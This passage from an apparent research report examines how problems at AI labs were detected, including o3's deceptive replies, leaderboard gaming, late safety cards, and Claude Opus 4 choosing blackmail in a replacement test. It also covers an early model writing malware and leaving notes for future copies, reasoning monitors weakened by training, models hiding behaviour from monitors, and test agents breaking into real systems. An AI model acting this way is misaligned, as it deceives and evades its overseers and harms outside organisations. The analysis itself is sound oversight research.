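The lab could only guess at the cause. OpenAI's training may have rewarded correct final answers without checking how the model reached them. Or o3 may have lost its earlier chain of thought as the conversation went on, so that when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it no longer had any record. Both ideas were hard to test because OpenAI did not show outsiders the full chain of thought.

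OpenAI said it was still researching how to reduce such errors, and it did not withdraw o3. In August it reported that the share of deceptive replies had fallen from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5's reasoning model, in conversations representative of ChatGPT's real traffic. These figures gave outsiders the rate that Transluce couldn't measure. In December OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) described an early method for training models to report when they had broken instructions or taken shortcuts. OpenAI was already studying the problem, so it is hard to say how much of this work Transluce prompted.

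### Private testing on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into a score for each model. Visitors would prefer a model with a 50-point lead over its opponent about 57% of the time. By 2025 journalists and AI companies treated the leaderboard as the standard ranking of chatbots.

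Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and a version called Maverick ranked near the top of the LMArena leaderboard. Developers soon noticed that the public version of Maverick wrote very differently from the ranked one, which was an experimental version tuned for conversation. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge for themselves. By 12 April the standard Maverick had entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

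Meta said it often tried out different variants, AiNews reported. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms and has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's recent language models, so his account adds only a little to what developers had already worked out.

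Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one entry. Several of them worked at Cohere, which also builds chatbots. In November 2024 they had asked LMArena why one of Cohere's models was getting so few contests, and learned that some companies were privately testing several variants at once. They then combined records of about 2 million contests with 5,800 they had collected from the site themselves. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from any university.

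A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If the variants' scores have a standard deviation of *s* points, the best of 20 will typically be about 1.87*s* above their average, and the best of 50 about 2.25*s*. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing 20 variants would add about 50 points. An earlier version of the figure suggested 100, and a summary in the revised paper still gives that number.

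LMArena objected strongly in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests, shrinking towards zero as new visitors voted. The two estimates differ mainly in the assumed value of *s*, which is about 27 for a gain of 50 points from 20 tries and about 5 for a gain of 11 points from 50 tries. LMArena had simulated identical copies, which differ only by luck, while Singh and colleagues had simulated a family of different variants. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argues that helping a company find a variant that really is better is part of a leaderboard's purpose.

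Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that could publish either score would choose 1,069.

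LMArena was probably right that luck alone adds little to a score once enough people have voted. Its defence of choosing the best variant is weaker. The Decoder reported that LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helped companies suit people's preferences. But the variant that Arena's visitors like most may not be the most accurate or useful one, and an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users had just done very well in A/B tests. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply skipped over companies hiding their other scores.

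The critics had weaker evidence for their claim that using Arena's data could improve a model's performance by 112%. They trained models on varying amounts of the data, and the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they measured it on a separate set of 500 questions with an AI as the judge. LMArena reasonably pointed out that this was not the same as winning votes from people. The two sides also argued over whether the policy on testing unreleased models was secret. LMArena had published its rules in March 2024, but in its reply it promised to state explicitly that every company could test multiple variants, which suggests the rules had not made that clear.

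The alarm changed the leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which only partly meet what Singh and colleagues wanted.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, even for private variants | Not adopted; companies see these scores privately and can withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants | No fixed number |
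| List every model removed from contests | Adopted |
| Show models to visitors more evenly | Usually equal chances, with exceptions |

Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that announces a model early on the site must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion.

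### Safety reports that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet, but published no model card. Reporters noticed the omission within about a week, without needing to run an experiment. On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model and that a report was "forthcoming". When *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) appeared a week later, Google still had not published a card.

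They cited promises Google had made on three occasions. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the safety tests it had run. It accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 countries that October. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in them.

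Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available. The card was six pages long. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

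Google's position depended on treating the March release as a preview, but anyone could use the model, and a dangerous ability would have been just as dangerous in a preview. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of a breach of trust and asked it, among other things, to count a model as deployed from the day the public could use it. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes Google's reply that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Google told Time magazine that it had given the institute the model only after the March release, so the institute could not have warned anyone before the launch.

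xAI went further when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published no safety report. It had not signed the White House commitments, but it had made the same promises as Google in Seoul. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised it too, as Futurism reported. Both worked for xAI's competitors, and OpenAI had itself published a card weeks late for one product and none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. None of that makes their complaint less accurate, since anyone could look for a report and fail to find one.

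Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether a company tested and found nothing, tested and found something worrying, or never tested. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* had described the same problem with Gemini.

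xAI published a model card and a framework for managing risks in August, about six weeks after the launch. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected in particular to the framework's rule on honesty, which let xAI release a model as long as it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. So public pressure had produced a document, but xAI still chose what counted as safe enough.

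### What researchers cannot reach

In all of these cases, outsiders depended on something a company had chosen to make available. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI had kept both, though it supported old versions for only a few months. Transluce had early access to o3. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants but never saw their scores, so they ran their own experiment with Cohere's models. They also couldn't tell whether any company had trained on the questions it collected from Arena, because companies don't reveal their training data.

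Contracts are another obstacle. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent research on safety and trustworthiness, so researchers who do it anyway risk losing access or being sued. None of the seven developers it discusses fully protected researchers acting in good faith. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists found that few had done so. The rewards that some companies offered were for security flaws, which left out much of what worried users and researchers, such as a model falsely claiming to have run code.

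In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise that a company will not punish people for responsible testing. ARVA, a group that supported the letter, said existing policies could discourage independent evaluation and also called for fairer access. The leaderboard study shows why researchers need this protection, because it required submitting identical models under different names, which a less tolerant operator could have treated as cheating.

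A researcher who finds a problem also has no agreed place to report it. A company's security team may not accept a report about a model flattering users or claiming actions it never took. Singh and colleagues sent their recommendations to LMArena before publishing, but there is no common rule for how long a researcher should wait for a company to respond or who else should be told. With a shared format and a central place for reports, researchers would not have to work this out each time. Whoever ran it would need to screen out junk reports, or it could be flooded with them, as curl's bug bounty programme was.

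Legal protection for researchers has improved slightly. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it authorise such testing and promise legal protection. According to CyberScoop, it covers research on unintended behaviour as well as security, and builds on a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from closing researchers' accounts. HackerOne's safe harbor could, but only at companies that adopt it.

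American copyright law is also a concern because it restricts bypassing technical protections. The US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for AI research, partly because it thought the relevant section did not apply to several common testing methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers could use this reasoning against legal threats, though other methods might still be risky. The office accepted new requests for exemptions until August 2026.

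In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside audits of frontier AI companies. Auditors may be able to see records that volunteers could not get, but the law does not obviously help a graduate student who finds a fault and wants to report it without losing her account.

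## What the companies' own tests and monitoring found first, and what they found late

AI companies can examine things that outside researchers rarely see, including unreleased models, training data and users' private conversations. They found some serious problems this way before anyone outside raised them. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it has published unusually candid accounts of its own tests and mistakes. Companies that published less could have had just as many problems.

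### Blackmail in a test of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card. In one test, Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic's system prompt told Claude to think about how its actions would affect its goals in the long run. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic reported that Claude did this in 84% of trials even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values.

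Anthropic had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, so that figure doesn't estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Still, customers were starting to give models access to their email, so it was worth knowing that blackmail was possible.

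Earlier Claude models, which people were already using, also chose blackmail in a noticeable share of trials. Anthropic found this by building a test in which the model was threatened with replacement and had access to somebody's secrets. Users were unlikely to discover it themselves, because few would create that situation.

Anthropic drew some lurid headlines by publishing the result, which a company that never ran the test would have avoided. Fortune noted that Anthropic released its safety report with the model, at a time when critics were faulting Google and OpenAI for releasing theirs late or not at all.

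### Apollo's advice against release

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found that this version deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some trials the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally.

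Anthropic had already noticed much of the same behaviour. It thought the main cause was that the early version obeyed harmful system prompts too readily, and most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic's staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes, because they didn't think the omission explained everything.

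Anthropic's testing before release revealed dangerous behavior in Claude Opus 4 and a training mistake behind it. Anthropic changed the model, whereas OpenAI had released its flattering GPT-4o update a month earlier despite its testers' doubts. But Apollo didn't repeat its tests on the final version of Opus 4. Anthropic relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like other released models. That conclusion may well have been right, but Apollo was better placed to judge whether the changes had met its objection.

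The tests were less effective at finding sycophancy. The system card reported little of it, even when the simulated users seemed manic or delusional. A larger investigation after the release found that Opus 4 was too encouraging in long conversations where a simulated user kept insisting on a delusion. Anthropic (2025) explained that its first, reassuring findings had rested largely on Claude's tendency to challenge delusions early in a conversation. OpenAI had admitted a similar weakness in ChatGPT after the Raine family sued.

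### The hacking campaign of September 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that in mid-September it had detected hackers using Claude. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. According to Anthropic, they had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few, using AI for most of the work. Anthropic banned their accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

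Probably no one else could have raised this alarm. The users were the hackers, so they weren't going to complain, and a victim who noticed a break-in couldn't easily have told that Claude was involved. AI companies had also built their monitoring to find this kind of misuse. OpenAI's investigators, for example, were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations well before they searched for distressed users.

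The public learned about the campaign roughly two months after Anthropic did. Security researchers complained that the published report lacked the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that would let other organisations check their own systems. Some also doubted that AI had done as much of the work as Anthropic claimed, and pointed out that the story made the company's product look powerful.

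The criticism of the missing evidence is fair, because outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for who the hackers were and how little they had done themselves. Anthropic's account is still believable in outline, and it included the unflattering detail that Claude had often exaggerated its successes to the hackers.

### Why tests missed the decline in Claude's answers

In August 2025 many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into replies, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

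The first fault that Anthropic dated, a routing fault, began on 5 August 2025 and got worse on 29 August, according to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic did not open an incident until early September, and it first described the faults publicly on 8 September, after fixing two of them. At its worst, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

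Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that makes an error and then corrects it can still pass a test that marks only the final answer, but a programmer watching it work sees the error and loses time. Anthropic's privacy rules, though good, also made the faults harder to find because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

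Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults, and denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand. Outsiders couldn't verify the denial, but server faults would explain why only some requests suffered. One customer complained in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that users had known about the problem for weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic traced another month of complaints, about its programming tool Claude Code, to three changes it had made, according to the blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026).

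### Why companies try not to train on a model's reasoning

Staff or a second model can read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that this has worked well but may be fragile under some kinds of training.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works best when training scores the model's actions but not its reasoning, because the model then has no incentive to leave anything out. OpenAI compares such reasoning to private human thought, which nobody punishes. If the grader can see the reasoning, it may lower the score of a model that writes "I'll cheat". The model can then improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

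Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks in every 1,000 and mentions the cheating in its reasoning on 90 of them. After training with such a grader, it cheats on 60 and mentions it on 12. Someone who reads the reasoning sees cheating fall by 87%, when it has really fallen by 40%. Cases the reasoning doesn't mention have risen from 10 to 48.

### How the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning came to light

In October 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in a way that "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their reasoning. It had no strict policy against such training but had moved away from it in newer models. It also admitted to "internal miscommunications" about the training, which became clear only when METR asked about it.

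METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. During the review, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that the model had not received negative rewards for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

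METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4 was very low, mainly because the model's abilities were limited, but it thought Anthropic was somewhat overconfident in its ability to spot hidden goals. The disclosure also made a result in the May system card less reassuring. Anthropic had used a classifier to search reasoning written during training, found signs of deception in only 0.15% of outputs, and said this gave it further confidence in the model. But training may have taught the model not to write deceptive reasoning down.

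METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the assessment or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. This isn't surprising, since there was no rule to breach and some of the people involved seem not to have known what was happening.

The review was a kind of police patrol, but METR could conduct it only because Anthropic had invited it. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic check its text before publication, though METR says Anthropic changed nothing. It managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers. The review still found something important because METR asked a specific question and didn't settle for the first reply.

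### The same mistake in later models

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it had "continued our practice" of not training on the model's chain of thought, a practice only a few months old.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its reward code access to the reasoning of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use, office work, and some science and mathematics. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. Anthropic didn't know how much this had changed the models' reasoning, but thought it might have made Mythos Preview better at keeping secrets.

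Anthropic kept finding more of these leaks after it had fixed the known ones, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report. That report put the share at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. The leaks may have contributed to this, but Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier Claude models, so it might have been better at hiding things anyway. Anthropic aims to reduce the share to below 0.1% with new controls, according to the investor news feed Webull.

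### Whether Redwood's criticism is fair

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, harshly criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It argued that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after an earlier, much smaller error exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood suspected that many teams were building training tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for checking them all, though it called this wild speculation.

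Redwood's argument about the work required is more persuasive. It thinks that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the grader received would probably have been enough to catch the larger error, provided the reader knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes were affected, 100 random samples would have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 0.9998). Redwood estimated that noticing the error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours. Building a process that caught most such errors before training might have taken one person a couple of weeks.

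The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. At that rate, a reader would need to check about 30,000 random samples for a 95% chance of finding one. An automatic test would work better. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a saved episode and checking whether the score changes.

Redwood also thanked Anthropic for reporting the errors and encouraged it to continue. It accepted that preserving readable reasoning had not been a top priority for Anthropic, whose safety case didn't depend much on it, and that Anthropic probably took more care over what mattered more to that case. This is a reasonable excuse for the pressure on Opus 4 but a weaker one for the 2026 errors, because METR's questions had already shown that Anthropic's staff could be wrong about what their graders had access to, and the company had since told the public that it was refraining from such training.

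Anthropic deserves criticism for being careless about a check that would have taken little effort, but it also deserves credit for disclosing a mistake that outsiders could hardly have discovered. If companies get only criticism for such disclosures, they will have less reason to look for the next error.

### OpenAI's similar error

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping this kind of pressure off its models' reasoning. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect the problem automatically, run it on past training, and found that it had given graders access to the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks. At that rate, a random sample of 100 attempts would have had a 78% chance of including at least one that was affected.

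OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much harm. It found that seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and that the models' reasoning remained about as useful to monitors as before. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused.

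Even a tiny effect could still matter over a very large training run. It might teach a model to stop mentioning something it had rarely mentioned, such as a wish for power, without changing OpenAI's overall measure. The reviewer thought there was about a 3% chance that the error had suppressed this sort of warning sign. The review also depended on trusting OpenAI, so a reader who suspected the company of choosing favourable evidence would not have found its case convincing.

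### What the checks were built to find

Anthropic caught Claude attempting blackmail in a test designed to give it the chance, and it caught criminals and spies by monitoring for them. Until at least early 2026, it evidently had no reliable check on whether a grader could see a model's reasoning, so the error of letting graders see it affected several models. Its quality tests checked whether Claude could do a task but missed faults that made the work worse along the way.

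Before releasing its April 2026 report, Anthropic tested how well its training monitor found known faults by giving it realistic reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough for them to count as a severe problem. But the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared when staff began using it for complex work. They exposed faults through use, much as the public does after a launch. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first let staff use it.

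Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a filter for dangerous biological requests did not run on 133 million conversations between Claude and contractors whom Anthropic paid for feedback. Someone had used a setting meant to stop the filter from blocking messages during internal testing, but it also stopped the filter from recording them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the disclosure to 14 August 2026. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations with a newer model and found no case of Claude giving an attacker real help. Sending a known dangerous message through the filter once a day would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

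A problem that tests catch can return. In 2025 Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4 was repeating details from a published experiment about a deceptive AI, because about 150,000 of the experiment's transcripts had got into its training data. Anthropic added hidden markers to the transcripts so that its software could exclude them in future. But people had already copied the files without the markers, and the transcripts got into later models' training data. Anthropic discovered this in 2026 while investigating odd behaviour in a new model.

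### When the public found out

| Problem | Who noticed first | When the company told the public | Time since first notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in tests | Anthropic, before release | 22 May 2025 | Not published |
| Hacking campaign | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | About 2 months |
| Worse answers | Users, August 2025 | 8 September 2025 | Several weeks |
| Pressure on Opus 4's reasoning | Anthropic, after METR's questions in August 2025 or later | October 2025 | About 2 months at most |
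| Biology filter not running | Anthropic, by about April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | About 4 months |

These disclosure lags are mostly shorter than those for the warnings inside OpenAI and Microsoft in 2022 and 2023, which took a year or more to become public. But the table includes only problems that a company chose to publish or that its customers were already complaining about. If Anthropic had not disclosed the filter or the reasoning errors, the public would probably still not know about them, and the table would omit them.

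After a search of 141,006 old evaluation runs turned up three cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If the criteria are public and someone outside the company can check whether Anthropic follows them, the absence of a report will be some evidence that nothing reportable was found.

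## How much went undetected, and how anyone could tell

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many problems at frontier AI companies went undetected between 2023 and 2025. Economists have studied a similar question about corporate fraud for longer, and they have ways to estimate how many frauds stay secret, even though those frauds never appear in court records or newspaper archives.

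### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. No single group exposed more than 20% of them. The SEC and shareholders' class actions, the main public and private ways of enforcing the law, together accounted for only 10% of the frauds that outsiders revealed. The others came out through an often unlikely mix of people, including employees, auditors, financial analysts and journalists.

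The SEC's record is a little discouraging for anyone who expects a new AI regulator to find most problems itself. The SEC had legal powers and companies' audited accounts to work with, but it was still seldom the first to expose a fraud. It may have done more good than this count shows, because a regulator can also deter fraud and act on what other people find, and a count of who exposed what includes neither.

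Dyck and colleagues also found that most of these people had little incentive to speak up. Auditors and analysts gained little from exposing a fraud, and employees often seemed to end up worse off. The exceptions were journalists working on large cases and employees who could bring a "qui tam" suit, which lets someone who exposes a fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered. The economists wanted to extend such rewards to corporate fraud in general. Extending them to AI would be harder, since a reckless launch may break no law and leave no money to recover.

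### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed

The 216 cases could not show how many frauds had stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. When Enron's fraud came out in late 2001, Andersen was auditing about a fifth of large American public companies. All its clients fell under suspicion and had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of missing the next Enron. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices also looked harder at these companies.

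The economists counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds, because they began before anyone expected it.

Suppose a share *f* of companies in both groups had committed fraud. Ordinary scrutiny exposes a share *d* of frauds, and heightened scrutiny exposes a share *h*. The fraud rate that the public sees is *f* × *d* among ordinary companies and *f* × *h* among former Andersen clients. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown *f*:

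ratio = (*f* × *d*) / (*f* × *h*) = *d* / *h*

If heightened scrutiny exposes every fraud, *h* is 1 and the ratio equals *d*, the share that ordinary scrutiny exposes. The counts below follow from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues published.

| Kind of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
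| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud suits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was that ordinary scrutiny exposed about one fraud in three (0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45). They based it on auditor-exposed fraud and corrected accounts, the kinds of misconduct that a nervous new auditor was most likely to find. They concluded that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because nearly all the exposed cases ended in settlements.

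The true share of hidden fraud is probably higher than two-thirds, because even frightened auditors must have missed some. If they exposed 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny exposed only 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. Enron also made people more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen, so more of those companies' frauds came out than in a normal year. This raised the ratio and made ordinary scrutiny look more effective than it was.

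All this assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If they were more dishonest, the ratio would exaggerate how much fraud was hidden. The economists checked eight measures of fraud or likely fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. This second check is weaker for securities suits, where the ratio was still 0.63. With only 53 cases, the true ratio could be 1 or well below it.

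Applying the one-third figure to AI companies would be a mistake. Chatbots talk to millions of people who can post the results, so some faults must be much easier to find than a false entry in a company's books. But AI companies had no duty comparable to publishing audited accounts, and outsiders cannot see most of what happens before a launch. The study's finding about smaller companies is probably still relevant. For smaller companies, the ratio for securities suits fell from 0.47 to 0.29, which Dyck and colleagues thought was likely because lawyers had less money to pursue. AI harms that are too small or scattered to justify the expense of a lawsuit may go unnoticed in the same way.

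### Estimating the total from two sets of reports

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture and recapture, and it also works with two channels that look for problems independently. If one channel finds *n*1 problems, another finds *n*2, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

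*N* = *n*1 × *n*2 / *m*

Suppose employees report 12 problems in a year and outside researchers report 10, with 4 in common. The employees caught 4 of the researchers' 10, so they seem to catch about 40% of problems. If their 12 reports are 40% of the total, there are about 30 problems. Together the two groups found 18 different problems, which leaves about 12 that neither found.

This works only if finding a problem through one channel doesn't change the chance of finding it through the other. But employees talk to researchers, and journalists read lawsuits. Suppose there are 30 problems, and the employees tip off the researchers about some of theirs, so that 8 of the researchers' 10 are also among the employees' 12. The formula now gives 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two groups have found 14 different problems, so only one seems to be missing, when 16 actually are.

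The estimate can be too low even if the channels never communicate, because problems that are easy for one to find are often easy for the other. If each channel has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 easy problems and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones, each will typically find about 10 problems, with 6 or 7 in common. The formula will then give a total of about 15 instead of 30. Problems that neither channel could find don't affect the estimate.

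Channels that specialise cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Users find faults in conversations and employees find faults in procedures, so their lists may hardly overlap. If they have one problem in common instead of four, the estimate rises from 30 to 120, and if they have none, the formula gives no estimate. The formula is therefore a poor tool for the episodes of 2023 to 2025. Some channels shared information, as when witnesses in the OpenAI trial had compared notes years earlier, while others covered entirely different problems.

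Public catalogues of AI incidents are not clearly a better source of data, because two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely heavily on news reports. Catalogues that draw on the same newspapers will list many of the same cases, and the formula would then underestimate how many are missing. There seems to be no published study that uses such a catalogue to work out who first noticed problems at frontier AI companies. Such a study would probably give journalists too much credit, because a problem often enters the catalogue only after a journalist has written about it.

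### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

The closest thing to the Andersen episode at an AI company came in 2026, after the period this report covers. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told Claude that the tests were simulations with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

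In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. They included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which also covered training, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of AI agents working for other agents. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

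Anthropic lists the kinds of transcripts it searched but not the dates they cover. It began running cybersecurity tests in February 2025, so some of the transcripts may be from that year, but all four incidents happened in 2026. The search therefore shows how well one company was watching its models in 2026, but does little to help estimate how much went undetected between 2023 and 2025.

Anthropic's ordinary checks had caught none of the four incidents, but four cases are too few to show how well the checks usually work. If they normally caught half of such incidents, they would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The same partner also built the tests behind all four, and each test had internet access open by mistake, so the incidents are closer to one oversight than to four separate ones.

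The ordinary checks failed because they relied largely on sampling, which measures common faults well but often misses rare ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

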